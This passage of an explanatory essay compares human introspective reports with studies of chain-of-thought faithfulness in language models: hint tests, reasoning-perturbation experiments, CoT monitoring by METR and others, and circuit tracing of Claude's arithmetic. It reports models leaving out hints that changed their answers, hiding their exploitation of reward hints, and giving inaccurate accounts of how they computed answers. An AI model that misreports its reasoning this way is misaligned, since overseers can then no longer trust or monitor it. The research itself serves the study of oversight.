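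Students who could see the original addition problem again made 13.3 statements on average, compared with 10.1 for those who had thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspected that the students who saw the problem again were reworking the sum and reporting steps they hadn't taken the first time. That is plausible, since anyone can reconstruct the steps of an addition from the numbers. But people who think aloud also leave steps out, and talking clearly interfered with this task, so some of the extra statements may have described real steps that the students thinking aloud had no time to mention.

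Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, thought that even thinking aloud captures too little, because people can say only one thing at a time but may have words and images in mind at once. He trained people to describe whatever they were experiencing at the moment they heard a beep, and they sometimes needed half an hour to describe a single second.

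Nisbett and Wilson said that their studies couldn't rule out accurate reports from people who were trained and then interrupted in the middle of a process. Hurlburt's method meets those conditions, but he had no independent record of the experience to check the descriptions against. He also deliberately avoided asking people why they were having an experience. Even a perfect description of one moment would leave out what led to it and what the person did next.

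### Which reports to trust

People's reports of their thinking are most trustworthy when they think aloud while working through a problem in words or numbers, provided that each step lasts long enough for them to notice it and the task leaves them some attention to spare. For example, if someone multiplying 17 by 45 says "three fifteen" halfway through, we should believe that she reached 315, the product of 7 and 45, as a step in her calculation.

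A report given within seconds of a short task can still be accurate, especially about the last few steps. It is less reliable when the person can see the problem and easily work out a plausible method from it. This makes arithmetic a bad task for reports given afterwards, though it is a good one for thinking aloud.

The wording of the question also matters. Asking about one occasion gives the person something to remember, rather than inviting a theory about problems in general, as "How do you solve these?" does. Ericsson and Simon cite interviews in which the interviewer asked pilots returning from combat to think of a time when they had felt badly disoriented and to describe what they had seen, heard or felt just before. An interviewer should also avoid suggesting the answer.

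People's explanations of why they made a choice need more caution. They can explain a choice well when they have deliberately weighed a few visible features, as in Morris and colleagues' studies. They are much less reliable when they deny being influenced by the order of the options, the presence of bystanders or something they learned earlier. An experiment that varies one of these factors can settle whether it affects people in general, but may not show whether it affected a particular person.

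Training might help people notice mental processes that they normally overlook. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a 2025 article, discusses how researchers could test this. Training might only improve people's theories about how minds work, so the article suggests training attention with something unrelated to the process in question, such as mindfulness meditation. If people then report that process more accurately, it is less likely that the training simply taught them what to say.

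## Language models that omit a hint they used

To find out whether something influences people, psychologists usually have to show it to one group and withhold it from another. A researcher can ask the same language model a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." If the model switches to A, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

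She counts only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. Let $a_0$ be the answer without the hint, $a_h$ the answer with it, and $t$ the option it points to. Then

$$\text{disclosure rate} = P(\text{mention} \mid a_0 \neq t,\ a_h = t) = \frac{\text{switches to } t \text{ that mention the hint}}{\text{all switches to } t}.$$

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 four-option questions, each with and without a hint. On 10 of them, the model picks the hinted option even without the hint, so she sets those aside. On the other 90, when given the hint, the model keeps its answer 54 times, switches to the hinted option 30 times, and switches to one of the two remaining options 6 times. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 12 of the 30 switches to the hinted option, the disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%.

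Some of those 30 switches may be unrelated to the hint, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. The 6 switches to the two remaining options suggest about 3 chance switches per option. Excluding 3 such switches to the hinted option would make the rate 12/27, or 44%.

This correction assumes that chance switches fall evenly across the options, which is doubtful when the hint gives the correct answer. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a correct hint, a researcher would have attributed those 16 switches to the hint and faulted the model for not mentioning it.

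### The first results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to their questions, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that the reasoning stays roughly constant while the answer changes. The answer therefore can't depend only on the stated reasoning, and the essay questions why anyone would have expected it to.

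Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint:

- someone suggests an answer, which tests for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear
- the conversation shows the model having already given that answer
- a visual pattern marks the answer
- data attached to the question lists the answer
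- a piece of grading code accepts only that answer
- a message says that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen's team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, which is unsurprising if the reward depended only on the answer.

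### Twelve open-weight models

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so a model couldn't reach the hinted option by solving the problem correctly on a second attempt.

The hints produced 10,276 switches, not counting the visual pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

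Larger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often. Two models with 32 billion parameters had acknowledgement rates of 81% and 56%, and size explained only about 7% of the variation. Young concluded that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but the 12 models differ in many ways at once. Their rates also depend on which hints swayed them. Claude classified 79% of cases involving unauthorised access as acknowledged, but only 36% of cases involving the model's supposed earlier answer, so a model swayed mainly by the first kind of hint will look more open.

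A reasoning model usually writes its chain of thought in a separate thinking text before it answers the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts in a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases for words connected with the hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers, while DeepSeek-R1 used them in its thinking but not in its answer in only 24% of cases.

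The search probably exaggerates the gap. The search terms included "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which often appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. A thinking text of several thousand tokens has many more chances to contain one of these words than a short answer does.

Young describes the models as suppressing what they had acknowledged. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and an answer normally offers a justification, if anything, not an account of how the model found it. The gap does show that the answer is a poor place to look for a hint's influence.

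Asking models directly for an explanation may not help much either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the experimenters inserted hints into the models' own reasoning text, which reliably changed the answers. When the inserted text was extreme and obviously responsible for the change, the models almost never mentioned it in their explanations. They disclosed plausible inserted reasoning more often, but most still did so at modest rates.

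### What counts as a mention

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three automatic ways of deciding whether a chain of thought mentions the hint, using the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 word patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them, although the paper's separate figures for each hint imply about 82%. When three language models also voted on the cases the patterns had missed, the total was 82.6%. The third method used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, which is the figure given in *Lie to Me*.

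The methods disagreed much more about some hints than others.

| Hint | Word patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer listed in attached data | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Models acknowledge a professor's influence less often than their use of a stolen answer when Claude does the counting, but more often than any other hint when the other method is used. Young's suggestion in *Lie to Me* that models find it harder to acknowledge social pressure than rule-breaking therefore depends on the choice of judge. The ranking of models also depends on that choice, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

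On the professor's opinion, the two methods gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. They would often have agreed by chance, because one of them almost always said yes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here

$$p_e = 0.973 \times 0.539 + 0.027 \times 0.461 \approx 0.537,$$

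so kappa is about 0.06, barely better than chance. Nearly all the disagreements went the same way. In 883 cases only the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did.

In a typical disagreement, a model writes that the professor suggested B and then that, "after careful analysis of the chemical properties", it also arrived at B. Under the word patterns, this counts as a mention of the hint. Claude does not count it, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. The mention is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the prompt contained a hint. But the case is in the sample because the model gave a different answer without the professor's suggestion. If the hint caused the switch, then "I also arrived at B" misrepresents how the model got there, even though the text names the professor.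 Claude's stricter verdict is therefore better for judging the model's report.

Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so it isn't clear how often either method was wrong by its own standard. The panel also saw only the first 4,000 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens) of each thinking text. Several models typically wrote about 3,000 tokens or more, so the panel could have missed acknowledgements near the end.

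These choices make it risky to compare rates between studies. Chen's team reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young got 74.8% with Claude as the judge and 94.8% with the patterns and panel. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

### An omission is not yet a false statement

A hint can change an answer without becoming a step in the reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes a chain of thought as a series of choices that hidden information can bias, such as which consideration to raise next. Suppose a model weighs five considerations and goes with the majority. Without a hint, each has a 50% chance of favouring B, so the model chooses B half the time. If the hint raises each chance to 70%, the model chooses B about 84% of the time. Every consideration it writes down may be sensible and may really count towards the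 answer, and mentioning the hint would not help it finish the problem.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They found that models mention hints more often when given more tokens, and that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the written reasoning. But a lack of space can't fully explain the omissions, because in the study by Chen's team, chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. The two findings are compatible, since harder questions might produce both longer reasoning and fewer mentions.

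The difference between an omission and a false statement is easier to see in a person. Suppose the loan officer's manager remarks that he would turn down a certain application, and his remark tips her decision toward refusal. She writes that the applicant missed two payments and has a low income. Both facts are true and both influenced her, but her report omits his remark. She would be making a false statement about her reasoning if she added, "I decided this without regard to anyone else's opinion," and about the applicant if she invented a third missed payment.

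A test that counts mentions fails all three reports in the same way, but it would pass a report that read, "My manager was against it, but that made no difference to me." Zaman and Srivastava are right that the first report is not a fabrication, but it would still mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the applicant would have been refused without the manager's remark. Leaving out the deciding factor is more serious than leaving out how she added up the payments.

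The hint test can show that a model left out an influence on its answer, but it usually can't show whether the model used the steps it wrote down. Testing that requires other methods, such as editing the steps to see whether the answer changes, or tracing the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues used tracing to find a case where Claude worked backwards from a suggested answer.

### Hints that take work to understand

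METR argues that we can't learn much about more complicated reasoning from the usual hints because they are too easy to use. A model can use "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, without needing to write anything about it. If a hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to use its chain of thought, and some trace of the work should appear there.

To test this, METR used difficult mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are nearly impossible to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts without help. It wrote 131 clues, some trivial and some hard. One of the harder ones gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. METR estimated each clue's difficulty by asking the model to solve it without a chain of thought.

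METR also distinguished two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue. The relaxed one allows it to show every major step from the clue to the answer instead. For example, the clue might be "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model that says it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23, fails the strict standard because it lies about its source, but passes the relaxed one because it shows all the arithmetic.

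The three models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, often failed the strict standard even on hard clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures among 21,272 responses to clues that required a chain of thought. So the models usually showed how they decoded a hard clue, but they could still omit or misstate where the clue came from.

METR then tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial. A reader may still be able to detect a clue that the model never mentions, for example when the model gives a correct answer to a very hard problem without solving it.

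If only 100 of 10,000 responses used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. METR's test may also have been easier than real monitoring. The models tended to ignore the clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed them to use one. The responses without clues came from different prompts and from problems that the models could sometimes solve, and the detector could have used those differences to tell the responses apart.

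METR limits its argument to behaviour that requires several steps of planning or calculation. It expects that a model could flatter a user, or take a job applicant's race or sex into account, without showing it in the chain of thought. For simple influences like these, the omissions that Turpin and Chen found remain a problem.

### Newer models

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its newer models rarely used the hints, which made the test less informative. Researchers repeated Chen's test in 2026 on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and every model still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong hints, and they rarely mentioned them. These results are preliminary, partly because an AI system ran most of the experiments. For many of the newest models, outsiders also see only a summary of the reasoning, which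 might leave out a mention of the hint.

All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer on their own at a second attempt. Removing the questions where this had happened reduced the typical gap from 34 percentage points to 19. Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers had found a larger gap in 2025, when they gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model can often support a correct answer with good reasons that don't involve the hint, whereas a wrong answer may be hard to justify without it. If so, tests that use only wrong hints may overstate how open models are about correct ones.

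### How far the stocking study is a parallel

In these tests, as in the stocking study, researchers establish an influence by experiment and then check whether the explanation mentions it. The hint tests give better evidence about individual cases. Nisbett and Wilson knew that position had swayed some shoppers but not which ones, whereas a researcher can repeat a question with and without the hint to get a good estimate of its effect on that question.

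The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers explained choices they had already made, so their explanations couldn't have affected those choices. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before it answers, and the hint may change the answer by changing what the model writes. The hint is also usually stated in plain words, whereas the shoppers may never have thought about the position of the stockings. The closest match to that position effect in Young's study was a version that moved the hinted option into first place, but it changed the models' answers in only 186 cases.

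Nearly all the shoppers also denied the influence when the interviewer asked about it. In the standard hint test, nobody asks the model whether the hint mattered, so omitting it isn't a denial. A researcher could ask afterwards, but the hint would still be in the conversation, and the model could guess the right reply from it.

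## Whether the written reasoning steps affect the answer

Besides checking a chain of thought against a hint in the question, researchers can alter the chain of thought itself and see whether the model's answer changes. A person thinking aloud can usually remember a step without saying it, but a model works from the text it has written. If it writes "24 × 6 = 144" while working out 24 times 36, that line both describes a step and supplies a number for the next one.

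### Text as a working state

Levy and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is the state of a computation, not a message to a reader. A state is whatever a process has to keep to continue, whereas a log records what has already happened. Altering a shop's log of yesterday's sales doesn't change what was sold, but if someone alters the 144 a pupil has written on her worksheet before she adds it to 720, she gets a different total.

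METR similarly recommends viewing the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan. Levy and colleagues object to this comparison because people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, while a model carries only the text from one pass to the next. METR's experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, but Levy and colleagues think that text which carries a computation may explain it poorly, because the most useful note for the next pass may be repetitive or unreadable.

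In simple arithmetic, helping the model and helping the reader do not conflict, since writing "24 × 6 = 144" does both. Experiments are needed to find out whether they conflict in other tasks.

### Four experiments from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced four ways of altering a model's written reasoning. The researchers mainly tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences before each answer, far fewer than current reasoning models do, so the figures are out of date, but researchers still use the methods.

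- *Early answering.* The team cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
- *Inserted mistakes.* A second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the first model continued from there. If its answer changes, it was probably using the text.
- *Paraphrase.* A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the text. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss.
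- *Filler tokens.* The team replaced the text with rows of dots. If the dots raise accuracy, the model benefits from the extra forward passes even when the text has no content.

One question concerned an imaginary people, 30% of whom own at least one television. Of those, 24% own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

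The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The first two columns of figures show how much the answers depended on the text, averaged over the places where the team cut it or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Text cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
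| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. Relying on the reasoning didn't always help. It changed many answers on the logic questions but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and accuracy fell on text completion.

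Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words but doesn't rule out every code. A model that added ten to each number it wrote, like the program in Levy and colleagues' Catalan example, would pass this test, because a paraphrase would normally keep the numbers.

The dots didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight sets. Lanham's model wasn't trained to use dots, though, so this result is weak evidence about models that were. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes later experiments in which dots or specially learned "pause" tokens did help models with some reasoning tasks. In other experiments, models trained on random or corrupted steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

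### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

Suppose a model is asked for 24 × 36 and writes that 24 × 30 is 720, that 24 × 6 is 144, and that the total is 864. A researcher deletes these steps, and the model still answers 864. The steps were therefore unnecessary, but they may still have been true if the model worked out 720 and 144 within a single forward pass. They would have been false if it used the difference of squares instead. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful even if the model produced it after settling on its answer.

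Inserting a mistake leaves a similar doubt. Suppose the researcher changes 144 to 134. If the model then answers 854, it used the altered line. If the model writes "24 × 6 is 144, not 134" and answers 864, it clearly used the text to find the error, even though its answer didn't change. Some of the inserted errors in the 2023 study may also have been too weak to matter, since the team judged only that at least 80% of them were plausible mistakes.

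A changed answer can also be misleading. Models usually state their conclusion in the last sentence or two, so cutting those sentences may remove the answer itself rather than a step towards it. Dots may also confuse a model simply because they are unlike the text it learned from.

Some researchers nevertheless treat an unchanged answer as proof of unfaithfulness. One measure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts it as faithful only if the answer changes. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, used a similar rule on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54, which means only that it gave the same answer without written reasoning 46% of the time. Under this rule, a model's faithfulness score falls as it learns to solve more problems without written reasoning.

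Mehta also reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.27 with one attempt per problem to 0.89 with five, which is hard to believe. The model made each attempt separately, so making more of them shouldn't change how often an attempt depends on its written reasoning. The increase probably came from the testing procedure.

The same ambiguity affects Lanham and colleagues' best-known claim, that larger models reason less faithfully. They compared answers given with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models relied less on the written reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. This could just mean that models that are better at addition have less need to write out the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*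 raises this possibility in its title and tests the claim on other families of models.

When a sentence is deleted, the model can also redo the missing step without writing it out. To prevent this, Tutek and colleagues tried to erase the information in a step from the model's weights. According to Šekrst's *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), they found that the answer depended on some steps and that others were decorative. Their method shows that the answer depends on a piece of information, but the model may not have got that information by reading its own text.

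### Influence, truth and importance

All of these experiments test whether the text influences the answer, which is a separate question from whether the text accurately describes how the answer was produced. The Catalan program that adds ten to its numbers depends on all of them to reach its answer, though none is true at face value. In contrast, a pupil who does long multiplication in her head and writes it out afterwards gives a true account that had no influence on her answer.

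A reader may also want to know which parts of the text affected the answer. Suppose a pupil fills ten pages solving a geometry problem, and every line is true and part of her work. She might have reached the wrong answer if she hadn't corrected one minus sign on page seven. A reader could follow all ten pages without realising how much depended on that correction.

### Measuring the effect of one step

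Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, developed a way to find such moments without adding anything artificial to the text. They take a response that a model has already written and stop just before one of its steps. They let the model continue from there 50 times and count how often it reaches the original final answer. Then they do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

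$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $s$ is the text before the step, $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer from there, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after step $a$.

In one of their examples, a model solving a competition geometry problem writes that it may have set up the problem incorrectly and will check. This sentence has no effect on the probability of its final answer. Much later it writes, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and finds a sign error in that point's coordinates. The probability rises from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of about 0.42, even though this check looks as routine as the first.

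Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate, so comparing the counts before and after a single step would reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring steps with similar probabilities. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. When they identified consequential steps using half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of those steps passed the same test on the other half.

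The method is less suitable when a model's confidence rises gradually. In simulations where the probability rose evenly over five steps, the method attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time.

Du and colleagues applied it to small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, solving mathematics problems. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 1.8% of the steps written by the smallest model. They were more common on hard problems. When the models reached the right answer, steps in which they expressed doubt or checked their work were the most likely to be consequential.

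A step can have no advantage and still be necessary. Suppose a pupil writes 144 in 90% of her attempts at 24 times 36, and then always gets the right answer. In the other 10% she writes something else and gets the right answer half the time. Before she writes the number, her chance of success is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

Writing 144 raises it to 1, so the step's advantage is only 0.05. Compared with writing something else, however, 144 raises her chance from 0.5 to 1. Du and colleagues prove that the two measures are related by

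$$A_{\text{other}} = \frac{A}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model would have written the step anyway. In this case, 0.05 divided by 0.1 gives 0.5. If the pupil always wrote 144, its advantage would be zero however badly she needed it. Du and colleagues didn't measure $A_{\text{other}}$ in their models, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are really the same.

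### Likely to succeed, or already finished?

Qwen3 has a "thinking mode", in which it writes much longer reasoning. Du and colleagues counted the responses in which, at every step from the first one on, the smallest model was more likely than not to end with the correct answer. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%. The 61% figure excludes the longest responses, about 19% of the total, which may well have been answers to the hardest problems. Even if none of those had qualified, the share would still have been about 49%.

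Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". Their experiment doesn't show this, because every continuation includes the reasoning the model has yet to write. A pupil who is good at long multiplication will probably get the right answer, but she doesn't have it when she picks up her pencil. To find out whether the model already had the answer, a researcher would have to ask for it immediately or use a probe to see when it was settled.

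The team also gave the same model 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, first as written and then with an added hint that an expert thought they had not. Without the hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step, compared with only 15% with it. The hint often made the answer so likely from the start that what the model then wrote made little difference. A model could therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the expert in a sentence that had no effect on its answer.

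### Can a reader find the steps that mattered?

Du and colleagues asked other language models to act as judges and estimate each step's advantage from the question, the correct answer and the full response. They scored the judges by how well their estimates ranked the rare consequential steps above the others. Guessing would score about 0.02. The best judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065 on five familiar sets of problems and 0.08 on a new one. Even a perfect judge would score about 0.6, because the measured advantages are uncertain.

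They then trained models, called critics, on steps whose effects they had already measured. The table shows how often the critics were right about the 0.5% of steps they ranked as most important. Random picks would be right about 2% of the time.

| Response ended in | Familiar problem sets | New problem set | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 55–60% | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| The right answer | 8–16% | 18–29% | 72% familiar, 56% new |

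The ceilings are cautious estimates, so a critic can slightly exceed them. The critics did well on wrong answers partly because the consequential step was often the one in which the model stated its answer, which is easy to spot. They did much worse at finding the steps that led a model to the right answer, and larger critics were hardly better than smaller ones.

This difficulty isn't surprising, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have done. The same sentence might keep one model from making a mistake and make no difference to another that would have been right anyway. Even a reader who understands the mathematics doesn't know how often this particular model gets the sign of point A wrong. The critics' failure shows that a reader who sees one well-written response can't reliably tell which parts of it mattered, at least for small models doing mathematics,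 but it doesn't show that the steps were false.

### Tasks that a model cannot do without writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that a model can do only by writing out its reasoning from tasks where it tends to write it out but doesn't have to. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues found that written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. METR's tests with hard clues support this finding.

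Which tasks need written reasoning depends on the model, so even if a model's written reasoning on a task is informative today, its successor's may not be. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that someone reading it is less able to predict what the model does.

Written reasoning can leave out something important even when the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave small models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They kept the cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so it couldn't have settled on that diagnosis first and justified it afterwards.

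They then removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and had the model diagnose the patient again, at least 1,000 times. If $p_1$ is the chance of a correct diagnosis with the fact and $p_0$ the chance without it, then at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct diagnoses depended on the fact. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least 20% of the correct diagnoses. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of them on average, and an entry about the drug thyroxine at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason.

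The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry affected the diagnosis mostly by changing what the model wrote before answering. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead used its text for other parts of the diagnosis and considered the patient's sex only at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and cut it off where the answer had settled. They then added the patient's sex to the question, left the reasoning unchanged, and asked for an immediate diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect of sex, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry.

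This result is compatible with the finding by Emmons and colleagues. A patient's sex can slightly influence many steps that are mainly about something else, unlike a clue that takes many passes to decode. Bürger and colleagues expect omissions to become rarer when a fact itself needs long reasoning, but they haven't tested this. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that selecting cases in which the text affects the answer doesn't guarantee that the text includes everything relevant.

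The largest model in Bürger and colleagues' study had 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Their method also shows only what share of diagnoses depended on the patient's sex, not which ones. Still, someone worried that a patient's sex influences a model's diagnoses would learn more by running the same cases without that information than by reading the chains of thought.

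## Model explanations compared with the computation inside

Removing a fact from the same cases and rerunning them can show that the fact affected a model's diagnosis, but not how the model used it. To find that out, a researcher has to examine the activations, which may contain steps missing from the model's written output. She can then compare those steps with the model's explanation, a comparison nobody could make for a loan officer or a chick sexer.

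### Tracing one answer

A model's activations are hard to interpret because most of its neurons, the units inside each layer, respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a four-step method to get around this problem.

1. They train a second network, called a replacement model, to imitate the first one using *features*. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
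2. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The contribution is the feature's activation times the weight of the connection, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contribute 3.
3. They discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps from the prompt to the next token.
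4. They test the diagram on the original model by suppressing a group of features and seeing whether the later features and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

The last step matters because an attribution graph is itself an explanation of the model and may be unfaithful. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement for a small 18-layer model. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, it predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. For each prompt they study, they add corrections that make the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly. But two systems can produce the same output by different methods, just as the pupil can get the same answer by multiplying in two different ways.

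Lindsey and colleagues hold some activations fixed during their interventions, which guarantees part of the agreement between the results and the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025 the team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" in a single forward pass and found paths that run in parallel. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces an estimate near 92. Another deals only with the last digits, using a learned entry that gives a sum ending in 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, because the last digit corrects it.

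When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although two numbers ending in 6 have a sum that ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such results.

The entry for 6 and 9 also turned up in places that don't look like sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which Claude had to predict the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. Claude therefore seems to use the same component for many additions, which is close to what Davies required for tacit knowledge.

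The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in a conversation. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got that, it said it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers traced this answer too and found the same features, so Claude had not switched to the school method for the conversation.

| Claude's account | What the tracing found |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A learned entry for 6 and 9 gives a last digit of 5 |
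| Carry the 1 | No separate carrying step |
| Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate near 92, made in parallel |

Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 gives a sequence of arithmetic steps, in the past tense, and at that level most of it is wrong. One could defend it as a description of the same sum at another level, where "carried the 1" just means that the ones add up to more than ten, so the answer has nine tens and not eight. That is true, but it is true of every correct method for adding the two numbers, so it doesn't support the specific steps Claude described.

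The interventions support this verdict. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features in Claude, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. In the school method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the last digits, so suppressing those features should also have affected the tens digit. The last digits of the answer did change, but that would fit the school method too.

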